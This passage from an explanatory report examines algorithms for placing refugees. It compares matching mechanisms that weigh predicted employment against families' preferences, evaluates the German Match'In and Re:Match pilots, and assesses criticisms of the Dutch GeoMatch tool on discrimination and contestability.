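People from the same country may compete for jobs, but the Swiss research on networks suggests that they can also help each other find work. An extra arrival may then improve the prospects of those already there, which submodular models rule out. A tool that spread out everyone with the same background would reduce competition but could also break up useful networks. Spreading people by occupation rather than nationality would be better, if agencies recorded occupations.

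### Limits and trade-offs

An optimizer can treat an aim such as balance between places as a limit or as a goal. It must meet a limit however much employment is lost. A goal is given a weight relative to employment, and the optimizer gives up some balance whenever the gain in employment is large enough. For example, an agency worried about backlogs could forbid any office from having more than five cases waiting, or it could add a penalty for each period of waiting, as Bansak and Paulson do. Setting a limit lets officials choose the result, and the algorithm then works out how much employment is lost. If they set a penalty instead, they have to see what result it produces.

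Hard limits make sense when other people's job gains can't make up for an unmet need. For example, extra jobs elsewhere don't help a patient whose town has no dialysis clinic. Slightly overworking a resettlement office does less harm, so a penalty in the algorithm's objective makes more sense for that.

Setting a strict limit where a more flexible one would do can greatly reduce the total gain, as Trapp and colleagues found when they required an average of three people per family. Limits can also conflict. When they also required every affiliate to fill at least 90% of its capacity, no assignment met both requirements.

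Many limits are flexible in practice. Swiss law fixes the cantons' shares, but American affiliates could exceed their approved capacity by up to 10% without further permission. Ahani and colleagues report that when a family could not be matched to any affiliate, HIAS staff could manually raise an affiliate's capacity or override an incompatibility. American officials once also considered limits on refugees' regions of origin, but later dropped them. The method that Bansak, Lee and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2026 allows such flexibility by penalizing backlogs and exceeded quotas instead of forbidding them.

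Officials can estimate how much a limit reduces employment before deciding whether to keep it. SEM could run past arrivals through its software with and without the origin quotas and compare the predicted employment. The difference would be only a rough guide, because the winner's curse could inflate it and the calculation would ignore both competition for jobs and the help that compatriots give each other.

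## Mechanisms that combine predicted outcomes with preferences

A placement tool could also treat refugees' own wishes as a goal or as a limit. Several researchers have proposed making those wishes the goal and predicted employment the limit. Officials would set a minimum for the average chance of work, and the software would follow families' wishes as far as that minimum allows.

### What refugees know and what models know

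Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym (2019), in *Matching Mechanisms for Refugee Resettlement*, argue that refugees' private knowledge could improve even the outcomes agencies already measure, including employment. A refugee may know, for example, that a friend in Lausanne will hire him as a tailor. SEM's register doesn't contain such information, so a model trained on it can predict little more than the average prospects of people like him. The paper quotes HIAS's chief executive, Mark Hetfield, on Somali refugees who left the places where agencies had settled them and moved to Lewiston, Maine. Lewiston had an established Somali community but a weak economy, so a tool that maximized employment would have been unlikely to suggest it.

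They also argue on ethical grounds that refugees should have the same say over their lives as other residents, and that it is inconsistent to talk about what is good for refugees without considering what they want. This argument doesn't depend on refugees choosing well, because officials don't usually stop other residents from taking bad jobs or moving to unsuitable towns.

The case for using predictions is that most refugees have never seen the places on offer. A family in a camp in Kenya can hardly know whether Boise or Buffalo has more jobs for people who speak no English, while a model can draw on the records of thousands of earlier arrivals. According to Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, governments also want refugees to support themselves, and fear that free choice would fill a few regions and create ethnic enclaves.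 Quotas can largely prevent that clustering by limiting how many refugees each place takes, but they don't help refugees support themselves.

### Choosing in turn, above a floor

Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller designed a rule, the constrained priority mechanism, that uses both kinds of information. It works as follows:

1. The government sets a floor, the lowest average predicted chance of work it will accept. The floor can't be higher than the best average possible within the quotas.
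2. Each family ranks the towns it cares about and leaves the rest blank. The software puts the families in random order.
3. When a family's turn comes, the software tries its first choice. If the town has a free slot and the floor would still be within reach, the family goes there. Otherwise the software tries the next town on the list.
4. A family that can't have any town on its list waits until the end. The software then places all the waiting families in the remaining slots so as to maximize employment.

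The check in step 3 is

(P + gᵢⱼ + R) / n ≥ floor

where P adds up the predicted chances of the families that already have a town, gᵢⱼ is the chance of family i in town j, and n is the number of families. R is the highest total that everyone else could still reach with the slots left over. An ordinary placement optimizer can calculate R, so an agency that already has one would need little new software.

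In the earlier example, two towns have one slot each for two refugees. The average chance of work at three years is highest, at 0.625, with refugee 1 in A (0.80) and refugee 2 in B (0.45). Swapping them lowers the average to 0.55, with refugee 1 at 0.50 and refugee 2 at 0.60. If refugee 1 chooses first and wants B, to be near a sister, a floor of 0.50 on the average allows it, but a floor of 0.60 means refugee 1 has to go to A.

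Refugee 2 may well want A. If so, the higher floor stops two people from getting the place each prefers, to keep expected employment 0.15 jobs higher.

The mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that no family can get a placement it likes better by giving a false ranking, whatever the other families report. A family's ranking does not affect which towns are still available when its turn comes, and the software gives it the available town it ranked highest. The mechanism is also efficient within the floor, meaning that no other assignment that meets the floor would suit one family better without suiting another worse.

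Strategy-proofness depends on Acharya and colleagues' assumption that a family doesn't care which of its unranked towns it gets, and this could easily fail with real forms. If a form has room for only ten towns and a family lists the ten most popular, all of them may be full by its turn, and it could then be placed anywhere. The family might have done better to replace one of them with a less popular town that it liked less.

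Leaving the form blank is also risky for a family that only wants the best chance of a job, because it then waits until the end, when the towns that would suit it best may be full. To use its place in the order, it would have to know the model's predictions and rank the towns by them.

### A test with inferred preferences

Acharya and colleagues tested the mechanism on the same arrivals as the 2018 backtest, the 561 families that one American agency placed as free cases in the third quarter of 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from earlier refugees' moves. A model predicted how likely each family was to leave each location within 90 days, and the researchers ranked the locations for each family from least to most likely to be left. They kept the top ten and treated the others as equally bad.

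| Placement | Average employment | Families in a top-three location |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own placements | 34% (observed) | Not reported |
| Floor too low to matter | 41% (predicted) | 25% |
| Highest possible floor | Just under 52% (predicted) | 15% |

Even with no effective floor, three-quarters of families did not get any of their top three locations, because families mostly wanted the same ones. The average correlation between two families' rankings was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

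Much of the rise in predicted employment from 34% to 41% comes from the ten-location limit on families' lists rather than from choice itself. Families who got none of their listed locations were placed using the model's employment predictions. With complete rankings, preferences decided every placement, and predicted employment was 36%, close to the agency's own result.

The apparent loss of 11 percentage points from following preferences is probably overstated. The winner's curse inflates the 52% more than the 41%, because the optimizer chose the placements behind the 52% solely for their high predicted outcomes. The top-three shares have a similar weakness, since they measure how often placements satisfy predicted preferences.

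Whether people leave a town is also an imperfect guide to whether they like it. A family may stay in a remote place because it can't afford to move. Acharya and colleagues adjusted for the cost of moving and found a similar trade-off, though even fewer families got a top-three location. They also found almost no correlation (0.03) between where a family would want to live and where it would probably find work. This is odd because earlier research they cite found that refugees in the United States moved mainly for jobs and to join people from their own country. Either refugees choose places that are bad for their employment, or one of the two models leaves something out.

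As the floor rose, each additional point of employment kept more families from their preferred locations than the point before. A government that stopped a little short of the maximum would therefore give up few predicted jobs for a relatively large increase in the number of families placed where they wanted to go. This pattern may be more reliable than the estimated size of the trade-off.

### Who chooses first

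A family that chooses early can use up most of the room above the floor. Acharya and colleagues give an example with two families and three towns that each have one slot. The chance of work is in brackets.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | A (0.1) | B (0.5) | C (0.9) |
| Family 2 | A (0.1) | C (0.5) | B (0.9) |

The average must be at least 0.45. If family 1 goes first, it takes A, and family 2 must then go to B, its last choice, to bring the average up to 0.5. If family 2 goes first, family 1 ends up in its last choice. Giving both families their second choice would also average 0.5, but the mechanism can't produce that result whichever family goes first.

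The order matters in larger groups too. In simulations with 100 families, the researchers tried 100 random orders for each setting. The share of families in a top-three location was typically 13 percentage points higher under the best order than under the worst. Picking the best order after reading everyone's rankings would break strategy-proofness, because a family could then improve its position by changing its rankings.

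They suggest instead letting the families whose predicted chances vary least between towns choose first. A family with the same chance everywhere can go where it likes without making the floor harder to reach. In their tests, this order did better than a typical random one. It would also help people whom an employment-maximizing tool serves badly. The woman with kidney disease in the earlier example would be among the first to choose, and could pick a town with a good hospital. But the researchers acknowledge that whole groups of refugees might regularly be among the last to choose.

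All this assumes that officials place a whole group at once. Swiss officers place cases as they arrive, so the date of arrival would set the order, and the software would have to use a forecast of later cases to check whether the floor will be met.

### Giving up a set share of employment

*Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (Olberg and Seuken, 2022) describes nearly the same mechanism. Olberg and Seuken arrived at it independently in 2019 and dropped the project when they learned of the other team's work. Their version, constrained random serial dictatorship, sets the floor as a share of the highest possible employment. With a 90% floor, for instance, officials give up at most a tenth of the predicted jobs. The mechanism is strategy-proof for the same reason as the constrained priority mechanism.

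They also propose the constrained rank value mechanism, which assigns all families at once instead of in turn. Each placement earns points based on how the family ranked it, such as 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. The software then chooses the assignment with the most total points among those that meet the floor.

Setting the points for each rank involves a judgement about fairness. In the example with three towns, a first and a third choice earn a total of 1.33 points under this scale and two second choices earn a total of 1, so one family still gets its last choice. If a second choice earned 0.9 points and a third choice earned none, the two second choices would be selected, with 1.8 points against 1.

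Olberg and Seuken compared the two designs on 20 simulated groups, each with 100 families and 26 locations (the number of Swiss cantons). Giving up 10% of predicted employment placed about 2.4 times as many families in their first choice when families took turns, and about 4.3 times as many under the points system. When families ranked only a few locations, the number placed in their first choice rose from about 8 in 100 to 27 when they took turns and 41 under the points system.

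These gains look much better than the American ones, where giving up about a fifth of predicted employment raised the top-three share only from 15% to 25%. The simulated families' preferences varied a good deal at random, which makes it easier to satisfy many families at once, and real preferences may overlap more.

The points system has the better results but isn't strategy-proof. It tends to give a popular place to the family that would lose the most points by going elsewhere. A family that wants Zurich but would be happy enough in Bern can therefore improve its chance of getting Zurich by ranking Bern near the bottom. This can backfire if Zurich goes to another family anyway. Olberg and Seuken note that a family would need to know something about the predictions and other families' rankings to misreport its preferences successfully, and they leave open whether any family would manage it.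 Their simulations assume that every family answers honestly.

### Families of different sizes and needs

In the designs so far, each family takes one slot. Olberg and Seuken say that agencies could add family sizes and services to their mechanisms, though the calculations would become much harder. Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym start from the problem of accounting for family sizes and services. Annie uses a model from an early version of their paper that gives each town a separate limit for each service.

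The first mechanism adapts top trading cycles. Each family points to the town it wants most, and each town points to the family with the highest priority there. Following the pointers from family to town to family eventually forms a cycle, and every family in the cycle gets the town it points to. The remaining families then point again, ignoring towns that no longer have room for them. This version is efficient and strategy-proof.

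Another version begins with an existing assignment, such as Annie's employment-maximizing one, and lets families trade, so that no family ends up somewhere it likes less than its starting place. An employment floor doesn't give families this guarantee, but trading can lower employment. In the two-refugee example, if each wants the other's town, they swap and the average falls to 0.55. Acharya and colleagues looked for a simple way to add an employment floor to such trading and found that doing so would reward lying. If the floor blocks the trade a family wants, the family can do better by pretending to want another.

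Family size also makes trading harder. Suppose a family of four fills town A, two couples fill town B, and all three households want to switch towns. If only one couple traded places with the family of four, B would have six people in four places. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that if towns limit more than one service, no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee finding an improvement whenever a simple chain of moves would provide one. Such a mechanism does exist if only the number of people matters.

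Their other two mechanisms also take into account which families each town would rather host. The standard aim is a stable assignment, in which no family would rather be in a town that could make room for it without turning away anyone of higher priority. School-choice programmes can always find a stable assignment because every child takes one seat. When families differ in size, a stable assignment may not exist, and checking whether one does can take an impractically long time.

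A simpler rule, that no family should envy a lower-priority family's place, can leave places empty. Suppose a town has room for one family with a dialysis patient and 50 other families, and the two highest-priority families each include a dialysis patient. The second family can't go there and would envy any lower-priority family that did, so the other 50 places stay empty. Delacrétaz and colleagues therefore ignore envy of families that don't use the service that ran out, and call the result weakly envy-free.

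Forms of deferred acceptance can find a weakly envy-free assignment. Families apply to their favourite towns, each town provisionally keeps the applicants it can take in order of priority, and those it turns away apply to their next choice. The "cascading" form gives every family the best town it could have in any weakly envy-free assignment, but a family can sometimes get a better town by misreporting its preferences. In one example, a couple applies to its favourite town and displaces two single people. One of them moves on to the couple's second choice and outranks the couple there. The other pushes someone out of a third town, and that person takes the couple's place in the first. The couple ends up with its third choice, although it would have got its second by applying there first. The "threshold" form removes the incentive to misreport by rejecting some families earlier, which can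 leave more places empty.

| Mechanism | Employment floor? | Strategy-proof? | Other main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained priority | Yes | Yes, if families don't care which unranked town they get | Efficient within the floor |
| Constrained random serial dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Families choose in random order |
| Constrained rank value | Yes | No | Most points for families' rankings within the floor |
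| Trading cycles | No | Yes | Efficient |
| Trading cycles from an existing assignment | No | Yes | No family likes its new place less |
| Cascading deferred acceptance | No | No | Best weakly envy-free result for every family |
| Threshold deferred acceptance | No | Yes | Weakly envy-free |

The two teams disagree about giving towns a say in placement. Delacrétaz and colleagues think it would make towns more willing to host refugees. Acharya and colleagues expect political trouble if some towns discriminate against certain nationalities. Delacrétaz and colleagues suggest that agencies forbid ranking by race or religion, but a town allowed to rank by language could get much the same result.

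The 2023 journal version, also titled *Matching Mechanisms for Refugee Resettlement*, adds simulations on resettlement data. They suggest that preference-based matching can suit families better while respecting communities' priorities.

### Ranking places one has never seen

A strategy-proof mechanism makes it safe for families to report their preferences honestly, but they may not have preferences about many of the places on offer. Delacrétaz and colleagues put the number of American localities at around 250, far too many for a newcomer to rank. Switzerland has only 26 cantons, but a refugee may have heard of just three or four. HIAS asked Ukrainian families to rank American locations, and *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues, 2023) reports that many left the list incomplete and that choices below the third might be poorly informed.

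One solution is to ask families which features they value, such as low crime, closeness to a city, or a community of the same religion, rather than asking them to rank towns. Software can combine the answers with data on each town to produce a ranking. This is much easier for families, but the ranking is another prediction. If the software wrongly estimates how much a family values a mosque compared with a short commute, the mechanism will use an inaccurate ranking.

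Acharya and colleagues propose telling families their predicted chance of work in each place before they choose. In their simulations, families gave up less to meet the floor when their preferences agreed with the predictions. But in the American data, the predictions were similar across families, with an average correlation of 0.75. Sharing them could lead everyone to prefer the same few towns, and in the simulations fewer families get a top-three place when their preferences are alike. The predictions at the top of each family's list would also be the most inflated.

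### The floor as an objective

A floor limits how far employment can fall, but someone still has to decide when to measure employment. At three years, a floor of 0.60 forces refugee 1 to live in A. At 90 days, the average chance of employment is 0.35 if refugee 1 lives in A and 0.425 if the refugees are swapped, so a floor of 0.40 would force refugee 1 to live in B. Where a refugee may live therefore depends on which outcome officials happened to record.

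The level of the floor matters just as much. With no floor, preferences determine all placements within the quotas, but if the floor is set at the highest achievable predicted employment rate, they can only break ties. A natural starting point is the employment rate under ordinary placement, so that choice doesn't leave refugees as a whole with fewer jobs than before. In the American test that rate was 34%, below the 36% predicted when placement was based on preferences alone. If the predictions were right, this floor would not have denied any family its choice.

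Acharya and colleagues suggest that officials could also compare the projected results for a range of floors before choosing one. This would technically weaken strategy-proofness, since families' reported preferences would affect the projections and so perhaps the floor. A single family among hundreds would have little influence, but officials could avoid the problem by using last year's preferences.

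A minimum average also doesn't guarantee any particular refugee good job prospects. Refugees who choose early can pick places where they are unlikely to find work, and those who choose late then have to live where their predicted chances of employment are high enough to keep the average above the minimum. Officials could set minimums for separate groups, as Freund and colleagues do, but each extra minimum would leave families with fewer choices.

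A floor on predicted employment guarantees actual employment only if the predictions are accurate. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* offers a partial remedy for tools that maximize predicted employment. Its method uses a past group of refugees whose placements and employment are on record. It changes the model's predictions for them as little as possible, so that the assignment with the highest predicted employment would have led to at least as much employment as the placement officers' choices did. On synthetic data, the corrected predictions seemed less likely to lead to harmful placements. An agency could use them to set and check a floor, though a correction based on past refugees may not work for the next group.

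## Asking refugees, and letting them object

Most tests of preference-based matching used wishes that researchers had inferred or simulated, but two German pilots asked refugees directly. Match'In collects people's needs and wishes before officials place them, and Re:Match also asked people how they liked their new city a year later. The Dutch reception agency instead added the GeoMatch software to a procedure in which refugees have no direct say in the final choice. Critics have since obtained many of the project's internal documents.

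### Match'In: sixty criteria and a ranking

Germany's federal states must divide the asylum seekers they receive among their municipalities, usually by quota. Match'In is meant to improve this step. The universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) developed it between 2021 and 2025 with Hesse, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate. FAU's *Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* (2024) describes the aim as a fairer and more efficient distribution that benefits both refugees and the places that receive them.

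According to Match'In's project summary, social workers in the reception centres record a person's health needs, vulnerabilities, family relations, qualifications, languages and work experience, along with preferences such as hobbies or a wish to live close to nature. Municipalities supply data on housing, the labour market and the support they offer. The software compares the two sets of data on about 60 criteria and ranks the municipalities by how well they suit the person. The authority treats the ranking as a proposal.

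This covers much more of a person's life than predicted employment does. A tool that records health needs can rank a town with a dialysis clinic first for the woman with kidney disease in the earlier example.

But ranking towns on many criteria requires someone to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose a refugee needs trauma therapy, has worked as a baker and would like to live near a forest. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

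| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma therapy | 10 | 4 |
| Jobs for bakers | 2 | 8 |
| Nature nearby | 3 | 9 |
| Total, all criteria equal | 15 | 21 |
| Total, therapy counting four times | 45 | 33 |

If the algorithm weights all wishes equally, it sends the refugee to B, where therapy is hard to get. If it gives therapy more weight, it sends them to A. The right weights depend on what matters most to the refugee, and nobody can find that in employment records. Designers therefore still influence the result after asking refugees for their wishes, unless refugees can also say which wishes matter most.

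*“Match’In” Pilot Project*, FAU's summary of the results, reports that the software worked within the states' normal allocation process and won broad acceptance, including from people who were sceptical at first. Municipalities particularly welcomed having their views considered. Collecting the data took a lot of time.

The researchers also concluded that different municipalities suit different people, and that Match'In's placements therefore fit better than largely random ones. The first conclusion matters because matching could not help refugees overall if every refugee's ranking were the same. The second is close to true by definition, since a tool that recommends places with high fit scores will produce higher fit scores than chance. Employment backtests have the same weakness when one model both chooses and evaluates the placements. A better test would be to place some people by the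 ranking and others in the usual way, then ask both groups a year later how they were doing.

The project's results report, *Match‘In* (2025), comes with published questionnaires, so outsiders can at least examine what social workers ask.

A second phase is under way in two states. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the team is extending the method from adults travelling alone to families, and adding criteria such as child care, health care for children and leisure activities for teenagers. This again raises the problem of weighing family members' needs against each other. A town may be ideal for a father who wants factory work but poor for a daughter who needs a special school. The team wants a procedure that considers every member without disadvantaging anyone because of age, gender or special needs.

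In Hesse, the team is developing an app that would let asylum seekers enter their own details. This would save social workers' time and let people answer for themselves, but they might also answer strategically. If people learned that reporting a need for specialist care usually led to a place in a big city, some who wanted to live in a big city might report that need even if they didn't have it.

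### Re:Match: one year in six German cities

Re:Match also tracked how people felt about their placements. Between April and September 2023, it moved 78 displaced Ukrainians, in 34 households, from Poland to six German municipalities: Kiel, Braunschweig, Salzgitter, Düsseldorf, Troisdorf and Rottenburg am Neckar. The algorithm looked for the set of placements that best matched people's backgrounds, needs and preferences to each city's services and capacity. By early 2025 the project had relocated 137 people and involved eight municipalities, according to Berlin Governance Platform's *Municipal solution for a sustainable migration policy*.

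The organizers surveyed the adults in the first group after one month, six months and a year. Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) reports the one-year results:

| Answer after one year | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would recommend Re:Match to other displaced people | 94% |
| Joining was a good decision | 88% |
| The matching system was fair and transparent | 72% |
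| The programme met overall expectations | 69% |
| The city still seems a good match | 63% |
| Plan to remain in the matched city | 45% |
| Feel like members of the community | 38% |

Only 32 people replied, so each accounts for about three percentage points. The share who thought their city was a good match had risen from 58% at six months, but that is a change of only one or two people.

The response rate was 68%, so about 15 adults did not reply. Of those who did, 63% considered their city a good match. The share for the whole group would be about 43% if all the non-respondents disliked their city and about 74% if all of them liked it. People who were unhappy or had moved away may have been less likely to answer.

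The 88% who thought joining was a good decision were judging more than the match, because the programme also brought them from Poland to Germany, gave them information before they left and helped them settle. Even among respondents who no longer thought their city was a good match, 88% were glad they had joined. The 63% figure is therefore the better guide to how well the algorithm matched people to cities.

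The project had no control group, so it is hard to know whether 63% is a good result. Ukrainians sent to German cities at random might have been just as satisfied, or much less so. Improvements over the year are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of respondents with close German friends rose from 33% to 56%, but most newcomers make friends during their first year wherever they live.

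The Berlin Governance Platform ran the pilot with two partners, Pairity and Salam Lab. People at Pairity and the Berlin Governance Platform also wrote the interim evaluation, *Re:Match* (Smith, Celeste and colleagues, 2024). They had good access to the participants but also an interest in a positive result, and participants may have hesitated to criticize the people who had helped them move.

After a year, only 12% of respondents were working, 3% full time and 9% while also in education. More than half (53%) were in full-time German classes, 12% were in other full-time education and 13% had retired. The organizers compare these results with a representative survey of 6,754 Ukrainian refugees in Germany, which found that 18% had a job after about a year. In a group of 32, the difference between 12% and 18% is two people, so Re:Match may have had no effect on employment.

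Most of these people would have counted as failures under a placement tool that maximized first-year employment. Many of them were mothers, and in the larger survey only 3% of women with children had a job. By the end of the year, 52% of Re:Match respondents had basic German and 29% had reached an intermediate level. Everyone who had found work spoke intermediate German or English, so the language students may have been using their time sensibly. It would take a longer follow-up to establish whether their studies helped them find work.

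Housing limited what a match could achieve. Private housing was one of the participants' main wishes, but a matching algorithm can't increase the number of homes. Dissatisfied respondents were not concentrated in any one city, and they mostly complained about problems common to German cities, such as the housing shortage.

### What a move reveals

Surveys are expensive and many people don't answer them, so researchers often look at whether refugees stay where officials placed them. Acharya and colleagues inferred the preferences of refugees in the United States this way. This method has the advantage of recording what people did rather than what they said.

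Re:Match looks much more successful when judged by how few respondents moved than by what they said about their cities. After a year, 91% still lived in their matched city and the rest had moved less than an hour away, but only 63% thought the city a good match and only 45% planned to remain there. Some of those who stayed had probably not chosen to, because Ukrainians who receive German social benefits can face limits on moving to another city. There are exceptions for jobs and language courses, and some states have lifted the limits.

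People may leave a city they like, so leaving is not clear evidence of dislike either. All the respondents who had moved, about three people, said they did so after months of searching for an affordable home. An algorithm trained on their moves might predict that similar people prefer small towns, when these respondents only preferred lower rents.

Moves also reflect what refugees know and can afford. Someone with a cousin in Hamburg has heard about the jobs there and has a sofa to sleep on while looking for one. Someone without contacts may stay in an unsuitable town because they don't know of a better one or can't afford the deposit on a flat. A model trained on moves would give more weight to the wishes of refugees with money and relatives.

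In the Netherlands, about 20% of refugees relocate, whatever their income. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GeoMatch's developers trained the Dutch version without data on refugees who had moved on to a second or third region, because they considered it unclear which region should get the credit or blame for those refugees' outcomes.

Excluding refugees who leave their assigned region from the training data can mislead the model. In an invented example, officials place 100 refugees in each of two regions. In region A, 30 people leave because they can't find work, and 28 of the 70 who remain find a job. In region B, everyone stays and 35 find a job. A model trained only on those who stayed would estimate the chance of work at 40% in A and 35% in B. It would recommend A, even though fewer of the people placed there found work in the region.

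The model predicts employment, but only among people who stayed in the region where they were placed. Alajak and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that it learns to send refugees where they are likely to remain rather than where they might succeed. The developers could keep everyone in the data and count any later job towards the region of first placement, which is how the Swiss trial compared its groups. That would measure the full effect of the placement, including moves. An agency could also record the moves as a warning that something about a region was driving people away.

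### GeoMatch in the Netherlands

The Dutch Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) houses asylum seekers and links those who receive a residence permit to a municipality. It began its GeoMatch project in 2021. In August 2024, the Dutch government's algorithm register still listed the tool as "in development", and Alajak and colleagues say the trial phase began in 2025. COA expects the tool to eventually help place more than 35,000 refugees a year in the country's 35 labour market regions.

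The Dutch target is whether a refugee has any job in any of the 12 months after moving into permanent housing. It is looser than the Swiss share of months in work, because a job that lasts one day counts as a success. Alajak and colleagues contrast it with a definition from Statistics Netherlands' wellbeing monitor, which requires at least 12 hours of work a week for six months. The developers described their target as a medium-term outcome and hoped it would promote lasting success. In the Swiss trial, however, the benefit of matching hardly showed in the first year and was clearest in steady jobs. The Dutch target would not capture later benefits or job stability well.

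COA aimed to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or about a third, which implies that only around 12% of refugees found work in their first year.

Since 2016, COA staff had already tried to place people where they had good prospects. In an intake interview, they recorded job opportunities, close relatives and medical advice as hard criteria, and more distant relatives or other ties to a region as soft ones. They then recommended a region. With GeoMatch, the procedure has four steps:

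1. A staff member interviews the refugee.
2. GeoMatch suggests three regions.
3. The staff member can add up to three more.
4. A different official chooses one region from the list.

GeoMatch does not take refugees' preferences into account. In its plan for the project, COA promised to match people's skills, qualifications and preferences with regional needs, but the software predicts only employment. If a refugee wants to live near an aunt in Groningen, the staff member has to put that wish on the list, and the official who makes the final choice can still reject it.

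Alajak and colleagues based their study on 35 documents that they and journalists at the investigative outlet Follow the Money obtained through freedom of information requests between 2023 and 2025. They relied mainly on COA's project plan, the developers' technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte. The journalists' own account, Schot and Davidson's *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt*, was published in December 2025. Alajak and colleagues make three main criticisms, some better supported than others.

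### Total employment and individual chances

The first criticism, which the technical documentation supports, is that GeoMatch puts total employment ahead of each refugee's own opportunities. The Dutch version scores a placement by the family's chance of work there, the effect on later refugees of using up the slot, and whether the region is already too full or too empty. A family can miss its best region because somebody else is predicted to need the slot more.

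Every placement tool that works within quotas has to make choices of this kind, as does an officer who places people by hand. The "inversion" of the matching problem that Alajak and colleagues describe is the familiar method of weighing each placement against the loss of that slot to other cases. The objection is still serious. COA told the public that the software estimates how likely a person is to find work in different regions, and a refugee could reasonably take this to mean that COA would send them to the region with the highest estimate.

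The critics also argue that weaker candidates end up in weaker regions. In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Alajak says that a region goes to whichever refugee has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there. That misdescribes the method, because the optimizer compares how much people would gain from being placed in a region, not how well they would do there. In the earlier 90-day example, refugee 1 had the better chance of work in town A, but the optimizer gave the slot to refugee 2, who had more to lose by going to B.

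Still, the critics could be right about the result, since maximizing total employment can send a weaker group to worse places, as in Freund and colleagues' example of two towns. Whether this happens in the Netherlands depends on the Dutch predictions. Alajak and colleagues warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not compare the regions that stronger and weaker candidates were sent to. COA could check it by comparing where GeoMatch sends each group with where staff used to send them.

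They also argue that the tool lowers total welfare, because it learns from past outcomes and has no data on which jobs each region currently needs to fill. Past outcomes do contain some information about demand, since refugees found more work where employers were hiring, but that information goes out of date, as it did in Switzerland during the pandemic. Showing that refugees do worse with the tool would still require comparing actual outcomes with and without it.

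Such a comparison may exist. In the freedom of information request *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch*, Schot (2025) described the Dutch pilot as a randomized trial with a control group, and asked COA for its success benchmarks, its rules for stopping early and the rate at which staff accepted the recommendations. No employment results appear to have been published.

### Nationality, sex and skills

The second criticism concerns discrimination, a sensitive subject in the Netherlands. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 43,000 parents of child benefit fraud, many of them from migrant families. The accusations stemmed partly from flawed risk models, and the resulting scandal brought down the government.

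The main evidence comes from 35 charts in the technical documentation, one for each region, which rank facts about refugees by how much they improved the model's predictions of employment. Age, the month and year of placement, country of origin, language, sex and marital status generally rank high, while work experience ranks low. Even in Twente and around Eindhoven, both centres of technology, IT experience had less than a fifth of the influence of facts such as age or marital status.

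Alajak and colleagues conclude that GeoMatch doesn't meaningfully match people by skill. The charts show that the model relies more on demographic facts than on work histories, but they are poor evidence about any one person. A fact's influence depends partly on how many people it applies to. If 2% of refugees have worked in IT, that experience could double their chances of a job and still rank near the bottom, because it would improve the predictions for only 2% of people, while age improves them a little for everyone.

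The charts also don't show who gains or loses. A model needs only one yes-or-no entry to record a person's sex if the data have two categories, so it means nothing in itself that the charts include "male" but not "female", though the critics take this as a sign of bias. The charts leave out the direction of each effect, so they can't confirm the critics' guess that being male raises the predictions. That guess is very likely correct, though, because many more refugee men than women find work early on.

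The Dutch version of GeoMatch scores a family by the chance that at least one member finds work, which gives most weight to whoever is already most likely to find it. In the earlier example of a couple, one partner had a 0.70 chance of work in town A and the other 0.05, for a family score of 0.715. If the first is the husband, a town that raised the wife's chance by 0.10 would raise the score by only 0.03, while one that raised his by 0.10 would raise it by 0.095. The formula doesn't include sex, but in families where the man has the better prospects, it favours towns where he will do well. Averaging the adults' chances, as the Swiss tool does, would count both improvements equally. COA could make that change without collecting any new data.

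COA received warnings about discrimination before the trial. The consultancy Berenschot, which carried out the data protection and AI impact assessments in March 2024, noted that GeoMatch doesn't use race, ethnicity or religion directly but does use country of birth and language, which can reveal them. One of the disclosed reports, as quoted by Utrecht University, found that some variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved" and created a high risk of discrimination. Deloitte's auditors added that the model was "fed more than it needs". Their review did not cover some key safeguards, so they could not determine whether the project fully complied with data protection law.

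The developers projected that GeoMatch would save the government €5.3 million a year through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. In a footnote, they estimated a saving of €4.5 million without predictors such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues see this as proof that "monetised ethnic profiling" is central to the project. The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since about 85% of the projected benefit would remain without those predictors. Berenschot found that the tool did not use them directly, so it is unclear whether the higher figure describes the version in the trial. Both figures are projections from a model's own predictions and may overestimate the gain.

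Dropping nationality might not achieve much if language stayed in the model, because one often predicts the other. Without either, the model couldn't take into account that a French speaker, say, might do better near the Belgian border. Alajak and colleagues suggest that researchers rerun the algorithm without demographic and procedural variables. If few placements changed, COA would have little reason to keep those variables. If many changed, COA would at least know which groups the variables helped and which they harmed.

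Discrimination law may apply before such results are available. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnic origin and age. An agency that treats people differently on such grounds generally has to justify it, even if average employment rises.

### Explaining a placement and contesting it

The third criticism, that neither refugees nor staff can effectively challenge a recommendation, has the best support, because the documents describe the procedure itself. Staff don't see which facts led GeoMatch to its three regions. The developers produced the charts of influential variables but agreed with COA not to give them to staff, on the ground that too much attention to individual predictions would give "an incomplete picture" of the tool's purpose. The work instructions offer no clear guidance on explaining the software to refugees. COA states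 briefly on its website that a computer system estimates people's chances of work in different regions, but says little about how the system does this or whether anyone can opt out.

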